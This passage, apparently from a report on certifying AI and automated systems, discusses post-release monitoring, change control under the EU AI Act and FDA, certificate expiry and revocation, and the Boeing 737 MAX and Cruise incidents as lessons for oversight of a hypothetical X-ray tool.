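belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Eight clean frames and two violations give a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method combines these values with the existing confidence in the claim, then moves some belief to disbelief because of the violations. Belief therefore drops immediately after a violation and recovers slowly during clean operation.

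This method is better suited to raising alarms than to judging whether a system meets its requirement. The penalty deliberately departs from the usual rules for updating probabilities, so a certifier can't compare the result directly with a required sensitivity of 90%. Herd and Heinemann tested the method only in a driving simulator, where the correct answers are always available, and they acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning for real use.

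### When the system itself changes

Providers often respond to a bad finding by changing the system, and the old certificate may not cover the new version. Under the EU AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider's original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change.

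If a hospital makes a substantial modification, for example by retraining the X-ray tool on its own images, it takes over the provider's duties. In 2026 the European Union specified the help the original provider must then give, which includes sharing technical documentation, explaining "known limitations and failure modes", and giving access for testing. This comes closer to a handover than anything the Act requires between a provider and an ordinary deployer. But a provider that has clearly prohibited changing its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to help.

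The Act's exemption for older systems may discourage repairs, because it ends when a system's design changes significantly. If the X-ray tool were exempt, its provider might lose the exemption by training a new model to fix the problem with chest drains. Device law still requires manufacturers to deal with unsafe products, so the provider couldn't ignore the fault, but it might prefer to add a printed warning instead of training a better model.

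Planning changes in advance avoids some of these difficulties. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial.

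For the X-ray tool, a plan might allow the provider to add a third make of scanner once the tool finds at least 460 of 500 cases on new images from that scanner, with no loss of accuracy on the other two makes. This would get a tested improvement to hospitals sooner, but the plan has to prevent a gradual decline. If each update could lose one percentage point from the previous version, five updates could lower the sensitivity from 92% to 87%. Each version should therefore match or exceed the certified sensitivity. The testers also need fresh images, because a provider that tries many versions on the same 500 cases will eventually find one that does well on them by luck.

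The FDA could also use these plans to require monitoring. A provider that wants permission to update its product every few months could agree to publish the product's sensitivity in use after each update. Hospitals would then learn whether the approved update process improves the product in practice.

### Audits, expiry dates and automatic revocation

Some AI certificates cover the organisation instead of the product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certificate typically lasts three years, and the certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year. Auditors might check whether the X-ray tool's provider has a monitoring plan, follows it and corrects the problems it finds.

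An organisation could pass such an audit while its tool misses 15% of collapsed lungs, provided it deals with the problem properly. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, objects that ISO certification shows an organisation followed the right procedures, not that a particular system is permitted to run in a particular place. But an auditor who reads complaints and interviews staff may notice that nobody looks at the monthly figures, a problem that software reading only those figures would not reveal.

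Saparning proposes a digital certificate for each use of a system, with an expiry date and a status that hospitals, insurers and regulators can check automatically. The certifier scores the system from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment with people's goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. Each score must reach a minimum, so a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the minimum. Under a similar rule for sensitivity, the X-ray tool would not have been certified, because the 95% interval for its test result started at 89.6%. The certifier could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident or drift, and anyone checking it would see the change. Saparning does not report a trial of the scheme.

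A shared, up-to-date record of the certificate's status would be useful, since a hospital might otherwise keep using a suspended product for weeks. Letting software revoke the certificate without human review is much riskier. Suppose the software revokes the X-ray tool's certificate after any month in which measured sensitivity falls below 90%. If the true sensitivity is still 92%, the pooled results from all 20 hospitals would trigger a needless revocation in about 1% of months, or in roughly one year in nine. If the rule applied to each hospital separately, a typical hospital would lose the tool in about one month in five.

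Revoking the certificate can also harm patients when the alarm is correct. Suppose the tool's sensitivity has fallen to 85% and radiologists catch 90% of collapsed lungs, whether or not the tool has flagged them. Across the 20 hospitals, 15 patients a month go undiagnosed with the tool and 100 without it. Even if radiologists catch only half of the collapsed lungs the tool misses, 75 patients go undiagnosed, still fewer than 100. Hiding the tool's result until the radiologist has recorded a finding would keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk of careless reading.

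People may distort the monitoring figures to avoid the certificate being revoked. A provider could argue over doubtful cases until the count is acceptable, and a hospital that depends on the tool might stop looking hard for misses. Automatic rules are safer when they trigger easily reversible measures, such as a warning or a second reading, and leave revocation to a person who can weigh the consequences.

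Expiry dates have the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the provider. If nobody collects data, the certificate ends, whereas under an alarm rule it would continue. The EU AI Act already limits certificates from the bodies that assess high-risk systems to four or five years, depending on the type of system. These bodies must also restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a set deadline. If hospitals depend on a tool, deciding on renewal several months before the certificate expires would give them time to find a replacement.

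### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down to stop it from pointing too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when it wasn't too high, and the pilots had to recognise and correct the problem.

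Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to a congressional investigation reported by Courthouse News, Boeing's own simulator data showed that pilots took more than ten seconds, a delay that could be fatal. Boeing did not share this result, and the law did not require it to. The certificate therefore relied on an assumption that Boeing's evidence contradicted.

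An alert on the MAX also had a fault, which Boeing discovered in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft. The alert should have told pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which fewer than 20% of the aircraft had. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines, although an employee suggested sending pilots a bulletin. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

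Boeing and the FAA both said the alert was not critical for safety. The FAA's acting head nevertheless wrote that it had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the certified design. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of the alert left the crew of the first aircraft that crashed less aware of their situation. Nobody can know whether a working alert would have saved them. The congressional report was written by majority staff, according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), so its judgements come from one side in Congress. However, its account of the alert draws on documents from Boeing and its supplier.

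Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to a US House of Representatives hearing memo (2019), the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that pointed pilots to existing procedures. Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying while the company worked on new software.

The FAA then estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged could lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years, Good Morning America reported. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* gives another figure from the FAA's analysis, 2.68 deaths per million flight hours.

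Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the 132 days after the Lion Air accident would have been about 11%, and probably lower, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the eventual fleet. That estimate, which might lead a regulator to wait for the new software, depended on how often pilots would fail to respond in time, and the crash had put that rate in doubt. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a later government review found that there was too little measurable data on human factors and that the guidance for assessing risk after an accident was a decade old.

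The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019. Its engineers had not fully understood the software before the first MAX crash, according to The Columbian. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it might affect the aircraft's safety. Managers were still reviewing their report on 10 March, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after waiting for more detailed data about the crash.

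The FAA had some reason not to ground the aircraft after the first crash. Investigators often don't know the cause within weeks, and grounding every model that crashes would remove many safe aircraft from service. But by early November the FAA suspected false sensor data, and its remedy relied on the same pilot response that the certificate had assumed. It could have required ordinary airline crews to try the failure in a simulator before allowing flights to continue. Likewise, if monitors find that radiologists overlook collapsed lungs that the X-ray tool misses, reminding them to read carefully is a poor interim measure unless someone tests whether it works.

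### Automated vehicles and the Cruise case

International rules for automated vehicles make this kind of feedback part of approval. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents after the cars go on sale, deal with any safety gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which also includes monitoring and reporting in service.

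UN guidelines give this reporting three purposes. Authorities can check whether experience on the road confirms the safety assessment made before release. Testers can add newly discovered situations to a shared collection of test scenarios. Other manufacturers can learn from a failure before their own cars repeat it. The X-ray tool's handover record does something similar, but only within one company. A competitor's tool could have the same problem with chest drains, and its provider might not hear about the study.

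This system depends on candid reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stopped car can cause another crash. The safety argument failed because it assumed that the car could recognise when someone was underneath it. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes are long enough to encounter such a rare failure by chance, but testers can now recreate the situation in a simulator or on a closed track.

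California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It found the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise's early reports to the federal road safety regulator had left out that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems often interrupted it and nobody pointed out the dragging. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay the regulator a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted that it had filed a false report.

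The suspension would be hard to justify on statistics alone, because one crash is weak evidence about a crash rate. But the crash revealed a specific fault that any car in the fleet could repeat, and Cruise had not yet fixed it. The omission also gave officials reason to doubt Cruise's other reports, which they relied on to judge whether the rest of the safety argument still held.
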